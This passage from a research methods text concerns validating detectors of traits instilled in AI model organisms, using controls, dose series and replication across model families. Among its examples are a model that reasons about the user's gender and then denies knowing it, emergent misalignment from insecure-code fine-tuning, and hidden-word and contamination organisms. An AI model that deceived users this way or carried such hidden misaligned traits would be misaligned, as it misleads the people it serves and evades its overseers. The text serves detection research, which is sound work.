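Kempf and colleagues found the same brevity in a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its answers averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the original. This time both methods found the harmful advice, although it was relevant to only 3.4% of the test prompts, so a large side effect does not necessarily hide a rare trait that appears in the outputs. But a detector that only counted words would separate both fine-tuned models from their originals without detecting anything about gender or finance.

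Before concluding that a detector missed a trait, researchers can check that the trait is present. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained newer versions of the gender organism and measured how often each one assumes the trained gender on questions unlike those in its training. It counts assumptions in the visible answer separately from those in the model's written reasoning. In one example, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that its answer should deny knowing this, so a detector given only the answer would receive only the denial.

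### Confound or consequence

Some of the extra differences in a pair are confounds, but others follow from the intended change and belong to the target effect *T*. For example, one organism recommends dresses to every user because it assumes they are all women, so the recommendations are part of *T*. Its missing code formatting is a confound because it has nothing to do with gender.

To tell a confound from a consequence, a researcher can ask whether anyone could build a pair that has the target property without the extra difference. If so, the difference came from the method of construction and is a confound. If no recipe could separate the difference from the property, it is a consequence. The distinction matters because controlling for a consequence removes the effect under study. For instance, matching models F and U on virology exam scores would leave a virology detector with very little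 to detect.

Data filtering makes the question hard. In the running example, the loss of academic prose is clearly a confound, since the laboratory could have replaced it with geology papers. But the removed virology documents also contain the names of viruses, the history of outbreaks and the basics of how vaccines work. Model F will therefore be worse at answering general questions about viruses, and a detector might respond to that alone.

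The missing topic is part of the target if the detector is meant to reveal that a developer filtered out virology documents. If the detector is meant to reveal that a model lacks dangerous laboratory knowledge, the missing topic is a confound, because a more careful editor could delete only the hazardous passages. A model trained on that corpus would lack the dangerous knowledge but still know about viruses, so a detector of the missing topic would fail to flag it.

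The same ambiguity affects Pythia. The second pass is a confound for a researcher studying duplicated text, but for a developer with a fixed training budget who is deciding whether to deduplicate a corpus, it is one of the results of that decision. The target property therefore needs a written definition, precise enough to settle such cases, before anyone sorts the differences.

### Listing the candidates before the test

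After defining the target, researchers should list the other ways the two models differ. They should do this before the first detector run, because someone who already likes the result can easily overlook a rival explanation. Measurements of the data, files and models are better than descriptions of them, which can be wrong, as with the mislabelled Pythia model.

| Candidate | How a pair comes to differ | What to measure |
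|---|---|---|
| Data volume | Filtering or deduplication shrinks the corpus | Tokens each model read, counted with one tokenizer |
| Repetition | A fixed budget meets a smaller corpus | Epochs, and the share of duplicated text within the corpus |
| Domain mix | Removed and added documents come from different sources | Share of tokens from each source or topic |
| Text length and style | Added data has its own habits | Length, lists, headings and code blocks, in the data and in both models' answers to the same prompts |
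| Model that wrote the data | One generator supplies the synthetic text | Names and phrases that recur across its unrelated datasets |
| Steps | One variant trains for longer | Number of updates and batch size, from the training logs |
| Learning rate | The recipes use different schedules | The whole schedule, including its peak and final value |
| Chat template | Fine-tuning changes the markers around each turn | The exact token sequence that reaches each model |
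| Hardware | Training or testing runs on different machines | Scores for one model on both setups, and differences in the training configuration |
| Release version | A developer replaces files under an existing name | Checksums and the similarity of the weights |

Even the size of a corpus can be uncertain. Biderman and colleagues put the standard Pile at 300 billion tokens in one place and at 334 billion, counted with their own tokenizer, in another. If the smaller figure were right, training would have covered a full epoch instead of 0.90 of one. They advise researchers to count tokens from the data loader, the program that supplied the text during training.

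Finding duplicates takes two searches, both described in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. Exact matching finds identical passages inside otherwise different documents, and an approximate method finds pairs of documents that share many short word sequences. Neither would reveal a second pass through the corpus, which only the training log shows. Comparing whole training sequences could also miss a second pass. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that EleutherAI packed several documents into each sequence, so Pythia's second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences.

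If the chat template is applied to only one model of a pair, a detector may report a large difference that training did not cause. The template is easy to forget because software usually adds it automatically. Brzozowski and colleagues deliberately left it out because conversational mode tends to hide what a model learned in fine-tuning.

Hardware can affect the weights through settings that people rarely think of as part of the recipe. In the attempts to reproduce Pythia, the type of processor made almost no difference to the weights, but the way the software divided each batch among the processors mattered more. The distance from the published model ranged from 2.36 to 3.75 depending on this division, a much wider range than the gap between the two corpora.

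A release name may refer to more than one training run. EleutherAI first trained three of the Pythia sizes with batches of 4 million tokens, then retrained them with 2 million. It also changed the learning-rate schedule of the two largest models so that the rate fell to a tenth of its peak instead of to zero. In March 2023 it replaced the old models with the new ones. Biderman and colleagues did not expect the changes to affect their findings much, and repeating their analyses confirmed this, but a pair with one model from each release would still differ in more than its data. Checksums catch exact copies and replaced files but miss near-copies, such as a corrupt "standard" model whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the deduplicated one, whereas a genuine pair of that size scored about 0.45.

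After taking the measurements, the researcher can rule out every candidate difference on which the two models match and set aside those that result from the intended difference. Each remaining measurement can then serve as a crude detector. If answer length alone separates the pair on nearly every prompt, separating the pair with a more sophisticated detector doesn't show that the detector measures anything beyond length.

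For models F and U, the laboratory kept the token count and the rest of the recipe the same, which rules out most of the differences in the table. The training data could still differ in domain mix, writing style and repetition. Repetition could differ because ordinary web pages share menus, legal notices and other stock text, so the top-up may have added more duplicates than the filter removed.

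## Pairs that have the confound but not the target property

Model F's corpus lacks virology and also contains less academic prose than model U's. To find out which difference a detector responds to, the laboratory has to train models with only one of the two changes each.

### The two-by-two design

For model P (prose), the laboratory keeps all the virology and removes academic papers on other subjects until the share of formal writing matches that in model F's corpus. For model V (virology), it replaces the virology with papers on geology and other unrelated subjects, so the share of formal writing doesn't change. With a rerun of model U, this makes four models, one for each combination.

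| | Virology kept | Virology removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Academic prose kept** | Rerun of U | Model V |
| **Academic prose reduced** | Model P | Model F |

The laboratory runs the detector on each of the four against model U. The pair U and P is the confound-only pair. Subtracting one cell of the table from another isolates one change:

| Contrast between scores | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| F − P | Effect of the missing virology when academic prose is also missing |
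| V − rerun | Effect of the missing virology alone |
| P − rerun | Effect of the missing prose alone |
| F − V | Effect of the missing prose when virology is also missing |
| (F − P) − (V − rerun) | Interaction: how far the effect of one change depends on the other |

If the interaction is zero, F − P and V − rerun agree, and the laboratory can do without model V. With only three of the four cells, however, it can't check this. These invented scores for three detectors show what can go wrong:

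| Detector | Rerun | P | V | F | F − P | V − rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

The column for V shows that detector 2 barely responds to missing virology by itself, so it would probably miss filtering by a developer who filtered more carefully. Without that column, detector 2 would look best, because its score falls from 10 to 2 when the virology is put back. Detector 3 responds strongly to missing virology, but without the column it would look useless, because the confound-only pair scores nearly as high as the real one. Either change alone is enough to push its score close to the maximum.

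Distances tend to behave like detector 3. Suppose the missing virology moves a model's activations by 3 units and the missing prose moves them by 4 units in a perpendicular direction. Model F is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from U and model P is 4 units away, so F − P is 1, even though the virology shifted the activations by 3. Running the detector directly on F and P gives the correct distance of 3, because both models lack the same amount of academic prose.

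Estimating the interaction as precisely as a contrast between two cells takes twice as many runs per cell. With *n* independent runs per cell and a variance of *σ*² between runs, the contrast has variance 2*σ*²/*n*, and the interaction, which involves all four cells, has variance 4*σ*²/*n*.

### What makes a control valid

A confound-only pair has to carry the same confound as the variant pair, at the same dose, and none of the target property.

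A control with too little of the confound makes a bad detector look good. Suppose a detector responds only to the loss of academic prose, and its score rises by one for each percentage point removed from the corpus. The virology filter removed seven points, so model F scores 7. If the laboratory removed only two points for model P, that model scores 2, and the difference of 5 looks like a response to the missing virology.

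A control that contains some of the target property makes a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose another detector responds only to virology and gives model F a score of 8. To make model P, the laboratory deletes biology papers at random, including a quarter of the virology. Model P might then score 2, and subtracting that from model F's score would leave only 6.

The laboratory can measure both conditions. Counting tokens gives the dose in the data, but the dose in the trained models matters more, so the laboratory should also check that P and F predict unseen geology papers about equally well. If P did as well as U on a virology exam, that would confirm that the control has kept its virology knowledge. An exact match is unlikely, so in CleanScore Opoku and Banahene state how large a mismatch they are prepared to assume and widen their interval to cover it.

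In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and compared seven training methods. A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so they adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until nearly all models with a given quirk showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a reference model. On prompts that should not trigger the quirk, it appeared 0.14% of the time on average and 1.0% at most, compared with 0.02% in models without the training. Even at matched rates, the detectors' success varied substantially with the training method. Without the matching, this variation could have been due to some models showing the quirk more often.

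### Planted benchmark questions

Opoku and Banahene tested CleanScore on models that they had contaminated themselves. The score is accuracy on a question's published wording minus accuracy on new versions, and the target property is having trained on the published wording. Training on arithmetic of any kind could also change the score, so they used four sets of training data:

| Arm | Training data | Place in the design |
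|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unrelated instructions | Neither |
| Related task | Arithmetic practice that shares no question with the test | Confound only |
| Exact exposure | The practice data plus the published wording of 60 of the 120 test questions | Confound and target |
| Paraphrase exposure | The practice data plus new versions of the same 60 questions | Confound and knowledge of the questions, without the published wording |

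No arm adds the published questions to unrelated data, so the experiment has no target-only condition and can't measure an interaction. Each of the four arms had 1,200 training records and ten seeds in each of two model families, for a total of 80 trained models. Opoku and Banahene averaged each model's score over all the questions, then subtracted the average for the related-task model with the same seed.

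| Model | Arm minus related task | Mean | 95% interval | Seeds above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Exact exposure | +0.020 | 0.006 to 0.034 | 9 of 10 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Paraphrase exposure | −0.002 | −0.009 to 0.005 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Exact exposure | +0.043 | −0.018 to 0.104 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Paraphrase exposure | −0.015 | −0.045 to 0.016 | 3 of 10 |

In SmolLM2, the score rose after exact exposure but not after paraphrase exposure, as expected if the detector responds to the published wording. Qwen's estimate is twice as large but inconclusive, because its scores vary about four times as much between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.061 in the clean arm, compared with 0.016). The width of the interval implies that detecting an effect of 0.043 with 80% power would take a little over 30 seeds. The only clear detection therefore came from SmolLM2, which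 was the replication, and not from Qwen, the model named in the registered plan.

The paraphrase arm is a negative control if the target is training on the published wording, and CleanScore passes it. If the target is contamination in general, the models in this arm are contaminated, because they trained on the test questions with their answers, and CleanScore misses them. Opoku and Banahene claim only that CleanScore detects training on the published wording, and a separate experiment with leaked questions led them to the same limit.

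A simpler control was available within each exact-exposure model, which had seen 60 of the test questions and not the other 60. In SmolLM2, the score was no higher on the seen questions (a difference of −0.005), and in Qwen it was 0.018 higher. A researcher who used the unseen questions as the control would have found no effect in SmolLM2, the only family with a clear one. Opoku and Banahene had predicted in their plan that the effect might spread. They think training on half of the published questions teaches a model the style of all of them, so the unseen questions also had some of the target property.

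This explanation also raises a doubt about the main result. If SmolLM2 learned only the style of the question bank, it might have learned the same thing from questions in that style that were never in the test. The related-task arm can't rule this out unless its practice questions resemble the published ones as closely as the published ones resemble each other. An additional arm, trained on unused questions from the same source, would separate the effect of seeing the test from the effect of seeing its style.

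### Documents assigned by coin flip

Similar text had a large effect in a much bigger experiment. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that judge whether a model trained on a particular document. The experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which has published its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. After pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, the model goes through a 50-billion-token stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues repeated this stage with the official data in the official order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents.

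They had sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, such as arXiv papers or Wikipedia pages, and were similar in length and in how well the model already predicted them. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. AI2's own run with the same seed served as the reference, since it was trained on the same text at every other position.

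The gain of a document *d* is the difference between the two models' average log-likelihood per token:

*τ*(*d*) = *L*<sub>treated</sub>(*d*) − *L*<sub>reference</sub>(*d*)

The unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm. A gain of 0.0421 nats per token means the treated model gives each token a probability about 4.3% higher on average.

ArXiv papers that were not in the training data still gained about 0.042. Insertion added another 0.0232, measured as the difference between the inserted paper and its partner. An inserted paper therefore gained about 0.065 in total, and only a little over a third of this came from its own insertion. The rest probably arose because 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, which made the model better at arXiv papers in general. Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts that were not inserted gained much less, 0.0107 and 0.0066 respectively.

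Differences in hardware and software could also have caused part of the shift. AI2 trained on 256 processors and Banaei and colleagues on 16, with somewhat different software, and the attempts to reproduce Pythia showed that such details can affect the weights. The comparison within pairs doesn't depend on whether the shift came from the data or the machines, because both partners went through the same two models and anything that raises all arXiv papers equally cancels out.

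In the two-by-two design, the partner left out of the training data has the confound but not the target property. Without such partners, a test can be wrong almost every time. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which had been inserted into the training data, the test classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding papers would make the wrong result more certain, because the shift between the two sources affects all the papers in the same direction.

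The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs whose documents were new to the model and inserted only once. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of them, and the average difference in gain was 0.0221. Only one model was treated, so another run or a model of another size could give different figures.

Banaei and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two references that an outsider could more plausibly obtain. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen inserted document scores higher than a randomly chosen document that was not inserted.

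| Reference model | What it shares with the treated model | AUC | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2's run with the same seed | All the other text, in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |
| AI2's run with another seed | The official text, in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The checkpoint before mid-training | Pretraining only | 0.603 | 87 |

The last column is the number of pairs that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs to detect, with 80% power, that a collection of documents was in the training data. It follows from *d*, the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation:

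pairs needed ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² / *d*² ≈ 6.2 / *d*²

For the three references, *d* is 0.71, 0.68 and 0.27. Without any reference, the AUC of the log-likelihood is 0.519, barely above chance.

A new seed makes almost no difference here because AI2's mid-training runs all started from the same pretrained model. Their scores on documents outside the training data differed with a standard deviation of only 0.0075. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that new pretraining seeds changed models a great deal. The checkpoint from before mid-training is a poor reference because it wasn't trained on the other 50 billion tokens, which helped the model on some documents much more than on others. An outsider would probably get somewhat worse results than those in the middle row, since AI2's other run used exactly the official data, and a reconstruction from a published description might not match it.

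One group of pairs failed as a control because the two sides came from different formats. For 278 papers, Banaei and colleagues inserted text from the LaTeX source, while the partner's text came from a PDF. The reference model had trained on neither, but its scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. With both sides in the same format, its AUC fell to 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF. Anyone with matched pairs can run this check. If the scores of a model without the target property separate the two sides, the matching has left a confound.

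### Insecure code, secure code and code for teaching

Model organisms for misalignment have two well-known controls. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

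The first control dataset paired the same requests with secure answers, to test whether any narrow training on code would have the same effect. The second kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. This tests whether insecure code is enough by itself, when nothing suggests that the assistant is acting in bad faith. Neither control produced broad misalignment.

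In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained new models on all three datasets and asked each model eight questions, 100 times per question. They also asked the questions inside a prompt about preparing class materials, which resembles the teaching dataset.

| Training data | Standard questions | Questions in a teaching prompt | Seeds (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
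| Insecure code | Clearly misaligned | Clearly misaligned | 4 and 10 |
| Secure code | Near 0% | Near 0% | 7 and 6 |
| Insecure code for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% for GPT-4.1, 0.3% for GPT-4o | 7 and 6 |

In the original study, the GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this figure comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because their answers were interesting. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

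The GPT-4.1 model trained on code for teaching is therefore a control that has some of the target property. Its misalignment appears when a prompt resembles the training data, but not on ordinary questions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports the same pattern with a one-line prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class, and the prompt had no such effect on the original model. The control does meet the dose condition, because these models still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the unmodified dataset.

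Together, the three models can distinguish detectors that would look identical on the insecure-code model alone. Each one is compared with the model before fine-tuning:

| What the detector responds to | Insecure code | Secure code | Insecure code for teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training on code | Responds | Responds | Responds |
| Insecure code in the training answers | Responds | No response | Responds |
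| Broad misalignment | Responds | No response | No response for GPT-4o, possibly a weak one for GPT-4.1 |

A misalignment detector that uses only answers to ordinary questions should find nothing in either teaching model. A detector that uses activations might find something in the GPT-4.1 version, and it would be wrong to count that as a false positive. The GPT-4o version is the better negative control, at least for the prompts that Dubiński and colleagues tried.

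Even secure code is not harmless for every model. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, scored the alignment of four models from 0 to 100 before and after training:

| Model | Before | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

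Fine-tuning on secure code did no damage to the GPT models, but it caused a drop of 11 points in Qwen3, about a third of the drop from insecure code. A misalignment detector that responds slightly to the secure Qwen3 model may therefore be correct. Schreiber and Goldstein account for this by defining emergent misalignment as the difference between the insecure and secure models, so any damage from ordinary fine-tuning counts as part of the confound.

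By that definition, models that are supposed to have the target property often lack it. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on both datasets with two seeds each. The difference was significant on both seeds for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and on one seed for three others. A detector that finds no misalignment in a small model trained on insecure code may therefore be correct.

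Costa and Vicente also give an example of a measure that would be misleading without the control. They had each model answer a questionnaire in the role of 100 different characters, ten times per question, and measured how consistent each character's answers were. Consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code. By this comparison, four fifths of the drop comes from fine-tuning in general.

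The share of the effect that secure code accounts for depends on the scale. Consistency here is the inverse of the typical spread between repeated answers, so a 75% fall in consistency means roughly four times the spread, and a 60% fall means two and a half times. Secure code therefore accounts for four fifths of the fall in consistency but only about half of the added spread. A contrast between cells is a subtraction, so its result can change when the score is inverted or put on a logarithmic scale. It is best to choose the scale before seeing the results.

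A control's results can also look too good. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) averaged the activation differences between each fine-tuned model and its original over 115 prompts, then tested how well the averaged direction separated the two models. For a small Qwen model trained on insecure code, the direction separated them with 99.6% accuracy and an effect size of 95.5. For the same model trained on secure code, the accuracy was 50.0% and the effect size was 0.0. Syed concludes that the direction reflects the content of the training data rather than fine-tuning as such, and recommends the control as standard practice.

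The recommendation is good, but the result is suspicious. The detector's accuracy was exactly one half and the effect was zero, which is what it would give for two copies of the same model. Fine-tuning on thousands of code examples should shift the activations at least slightly, as Minder and colleagues found for many kinds of narrow training, and even a small consistent shift would separate the models better than chance. Syed does not report any change in the secure-code model's behaviour, so the training may have had almost no effect, or the software may have failed to apply it. In either case, the confound would have been almost absent from the control. Checking whether the control model had become better at writing secure code would have shown whether the training took effect. The study also had only one such control, for one of its four models.

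### When nobody can build the control

A confound-only pair is sometimes impossible to make or too expensive. An auditor comparing two released models can't retrain either, and a laboratory may have the budget for F and U but not P.

One option is to look for the control inside the existing pair, as Banaei and colleagues did with documents. Suppose the detector measures how much worse model F predicts virology papers than model U does. The laboratory can make the same measurement on geology papers of similar length and style, which the filter left alone, and subtract:

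*M* = [*L*<sub>U</sub>(virology) − *L*<sub>F</sub>(virology)] − [*L*<sub>U</sub>(geology) − *L*<sub>F</sub>(geology)]

If F is worse by 0.09 nats per token on virology and by 0.05 on geology, 0.05 of the virology loss is probably due to the missing academic prose and the remaining 0.04 to the missing virology. This assumes that losing the prose would have hurt both subjects equally. In the OLMo study a coin flip made that true on average, but here the filter chose the documents. The assumption is more believable if F is also worse by about 0.05 on other subjects, such as astronomy and botany. The method works only for detectors that can test particular texts, not for those that give a single distance between two whole models.

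Varying the dose of the target is another option. If the confound stays the same while the dose changes, a signed score should follow

*S* = *a* + *b* × dose

where *a* contains the confound and *b* is the effect of the target per unit. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The gain over the partner rose from 0.0232 for one copy to 0.0802 for four, 0.1593 for eight and 0.7258 for 32, almost exactly in proportion. All these papers were in the same model, which had seen the same total amount of arXiv text, so the general improvement on arXiv papers can't explain the slope.

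The dose of zero is the most informative point in such a series. Opoku and Banahene describe a study by Xiao and Cheng (2026), who compared models' accuracy on original and paraphrased benchmark questions. On HellaSwag, even clean models were about 0.21 more accurate on the originals. Without a clean model for comparison, that gap would look like serious contamination. After correcting for the clean models' gap, Xiao and Cheng found a gap of 0.187 in models trained on test questions and −0.012 in models trained only on the legitimate training questions.

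A dose series fails if the confound changes along with the target. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in varying proportions. As the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, the rate of misaligned answers under a prompt that asked for answers in the form of code rose from 22.3% to 25.0% for GPT-4o, and from 31.2% to 43.3% for GPT-4.1. But the share of ordinary conversation fell at the same time, so a detector that responded only to narrow training would probably also show a rising curve. Replacing insecure code with secure code, while keeping the amount of conversation fixed, would avoid this.

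Misalignment also does not always rise with the share of insecure code. On some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined, and extra seeds confirmed that this was not noise. Without the coding prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% at every share up to 90%. If a detector's score stays flat or falls as the share increases, this is therefore weak evidence against the detector unless the target property rises with the share on the same prompts.

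Finally, a suitable pair may already exist in a public collection. AI2 released its OLMo 2 mid-training with three seeds, so Banaei and colleagues could download a seed-only pair instead of training one. DataDecide, the collection that Chang and colleagues used, might contain confound-only pairs. For models F and U, the laboratory would look there for two pretraining datasets with similar amounts of virology but different amounts of academic prose.

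Such datasets will also differ in other ways, and the laboratory can't control the size of the difference in academic prose. It can look for several pairs, some with a smaller difference than F and U have and some with a larger one. If the detector's score rises steadily with that difference and the score for F and U falls on the same line, academic prose is enough to explain it. If F and U are similar to the DataDecide models in size and training, a score far above the line would suggest that the detector responds to something else, possibly the virology.

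## Replication across several variant families

A confound-only pair controls only for a confound that somebody has noticed. Extra seeds don't remove the others, because every rerun of a recipe reproduces them. Averaging a signed score over more runs shrinks *R* and *N*, so the average approaches *T* + *C*. Twenty runs of each recipe could therefore give a tiny p-value even if *T* were zero.

Pairs in a variant family share a base model, a corpus or a construction method, so a laboratory can change *C* only by using pairs from another family. To replicate a result across families, it keeps the target property the same and changes as much else as possible.

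### What should change between families

| What changes | Confounds that are then unlikely to recur |
|---|---|
| Base model | Peculiarities of one tokenizer, architecture or pretraining run |
| Corpus | Its mix of subjects, its writing style and its duplicates |
| Method that instils the trait | Traces of narrow fine-tuning, phrases from one text generator, damage to general abilities |

For the running example, a second laboratory could take another developer's finished model and train two copies further, one on virology papers and one on geology papers of similar length and style. The copies would differ in their exposure to virology but hardly at all in their exposure to academic prose. A detector that responds to formal writing rather than virology would separate F from U but fail on this pair.

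Families that look separate may still share a confound. For example, five sets of model organisms all mention Dr. Elena Rodriguez. Ancestry also matters more than brand name when grouping models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) grouped the DeepSeek-R1 models with Qwen2.5 when checking a detector's thresholds, because they were built on it.

### Dividing a budget between families and runs

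Suppose a laboratory compares each run of an altered recipe with its family's original model and gets one estimate of the effect. With *m* families and *n* runs in total, divided equally, the variance of the average effect is

*σ*²<sub>family</sub> / *m* + *σ*²<sub>run</sub> / *n*

The first term shrinks only when the laboratory adds families. If the standard deviation is 0.8 between families and 0.5 between runs, 12 runs give very different results depending on how the laboratory divides them:

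| Design | Calculation | Standard error | With unlimited runs per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 family, 12 runs | √(0.64/1 + 0.25/12) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 4 families, 3 runs each | √(0.64/4 + 0.25/12) | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 12 families, 1 run each | √(0.64/12 + 0.25/12) | 0.27 | 0.23 |

A laboratory with one family would not notice the problem because it would see only the spread between its own runs. It would report a standard error of 0.5/√12 = 0.14, less than a fifth of the real figure. With several families, the safe method is to average within each family first, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages.

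Twelve families with one run each give the most precise average, but if the detector fails in one of them, the laboratory can't tell whether the family is difficult or the run was unlucky. New families also take more resources than reruns. The formula that Lanyon and colleagues derived for two-stage training applies here, with families as the early stage. If setting up a family takes as many resources as ten runs, the best number of runs per family is √(0.25/0.64 × 10), or about two.

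All this assumes that the families are independent. If their effects have correlation *ρ* with one another, even with unlimited runs *m* families are worth only

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, twelve families are worth fewer than two.

Only one study of model organisms has measured how detectors' scores vary with both the training method and the seed. Szablewski and colleagues retrained their cake-fact organisms with two more data orders, and the scores changed far less than they did between training methods. However, the cake-fact organisms were generally hard to detect, and scores near zero have little room to vary.

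### Ten organisms from four construction methods

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms. They counted an organism as found if the method produced a feature that passed their checks, which included steering the model with it and reading the texts that activated it most. Delta-Crosscoder found all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features (DSF) found six, and a standard crosscoder that keeps 400 features active found four.

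| Construction method | Base model | Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | Standard crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice on medicine, finance or sports | Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The same three kinds of advice | Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Synthetic documents with false facts | Llama | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Word game in which the model hides "gold" | Gemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number sequences that pass on a liking for cats | Qwen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

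These misses are what Kassem and colleagues call "method-level false positives", which they report at rates of 0%, 40% and 60%. The closest thing to an actual false positive is a feature that the method nominates but that has no effect. Delta-Crosscoder nominates three features per organism, and in most cases only the highest-ranked one affected the behaviour.

The ten organisms are not ten independent replicates, because six come from one construction method, and within each group of three, every detector found either all or none. DSF found all five organisms on Qwen and Gemma but only one of the five on Llama. A single problem with Llama could explain all four misses, so the evidence that Delta-Crosscoder is better than DSF comes from one base-model family. The evidence that Delta-Crosscoder works at all is broader, covering three base-model families and four construction methods.

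The liking for cats is the least convincing of its ten successes. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on ordinary prompts, and in the original model it increased talk of animals in general. All four construction methods involve narrow fine-tuning, so the results cannot show whether the detector would find a trait that arose in broad training.

### The fine-tuning signature on a second base model

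Chen and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of their supervised fine-tuning result on Qwen3-1.7B, changing the base model and the dictionaries together. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with four seeds and analyzed it with Llama-Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders from a different research group.

| Base model | Distance between runs | Distance from the original model | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
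| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |

The signature therefore can't be explained by a peculiarity of Qwen or its autoencoders. The second family also strengthens the statistical evidence. In each family, the fine-tuned result falls outside the band of four seeded runs, which gives a p-value of at most 1/5. If fine-tuning had no effect in either family and the two sets of runs were independent, the probability of both results would be at most 1/25. Eight runs across two families therefore give a slightly lower bound than 0.05, which would take 19 runs in a single family. However, the combined test shows only that fine-tuning had an effect in at least one of the families.

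The study still covers only one kind of supervised fine-tuning. On Qwen, the training data consisted of 900 examples of calling software functions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that any narrow fine-tuning may leave the same signature. Changing the base model doesn't test that possibility, but adding a family fine-tuned on broad chat data would.

### DataDecide as ready-made families

Most groups can't afford to pretrain new families, but Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released 1,050 pretrained models in *DataDecide*, covering 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Pretraining took about 820,000 GPU-hours. At each size, all recipes use the same architecture, hyperparameters and planned number of training tokens, which removes several common confounds.

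Many of the recipes are edited versions of others. For example, the Dolma 1.7 corpus comes with and without its Reddit posts, and with and without its computer code. These versions make good variant pairs, but they all belong to one family because nobody removed the same material from a second corpus. Magnusson and colleagues did apply quality filtering to two web corpora, keeping the 20% of documents in each that a quality classifier ranked highest. A detector of quality filtering should separate models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both corpora.

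Only the largest size has three complete runs per recipe. At the other sizes, the second and third runs stop after 25% of the planned compute, so a seed-only pair there has to use partly trained models. A confound in a corpus affects every model trained on it, so the different sizes do not count as separate families.

Three seeds per recipe can't settle a comparison between two recipes, because a two-sided permutation test on three runs against three can't give a p-value below 0.10. An ordinary t-test makes more assumptions and still needs a large effect. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations between runs of up to 2 percentage points of accuracy at the largest size. With a standard deviation of 2 points, two recipes would have to differ by about 4.5 points to reach significance at the 5% level.

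Pooling makes much better use of the collection because the 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and a researcher can count how often the detector correctly orders two recipes by, for example, their share of academic prose. Magnusson and colleagues use the same kind of count, which they call decision accuracy, to test whether small models predict which corpus is best for large ones. Rankings of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs.

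But the 300 pairs are not independent, because each recipe appears in 24 of them. A score unrelated to academic prose would order half of the pairs correctly on average. If the pairs were independent, the standard deviation of that share would be 2.9 percentage points, and a detector that ordered 60% correctly would look highly significant. For 25 recipes in random order, the standard deviation is actually 7.1 points, so 60% is unremarkable.

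All the Dolma recipes have most of their text in common, which widens the uncertainty further. A suitable permutation test shuffles the documented property among whole recipes and recounts all 300 pairs each time. A stricter version treats each group of related recipes as one unit.

Chang and colleagues kept to the same principle in their refusal study, where they resampled whole data recipes to calculate their intervals.

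### Results that failed to transfer

Two recent collections of model organisms vary the training method while keeping the hidden behaviour the same. In both, success on models trained with one method poorly predicted success on models trained with another.

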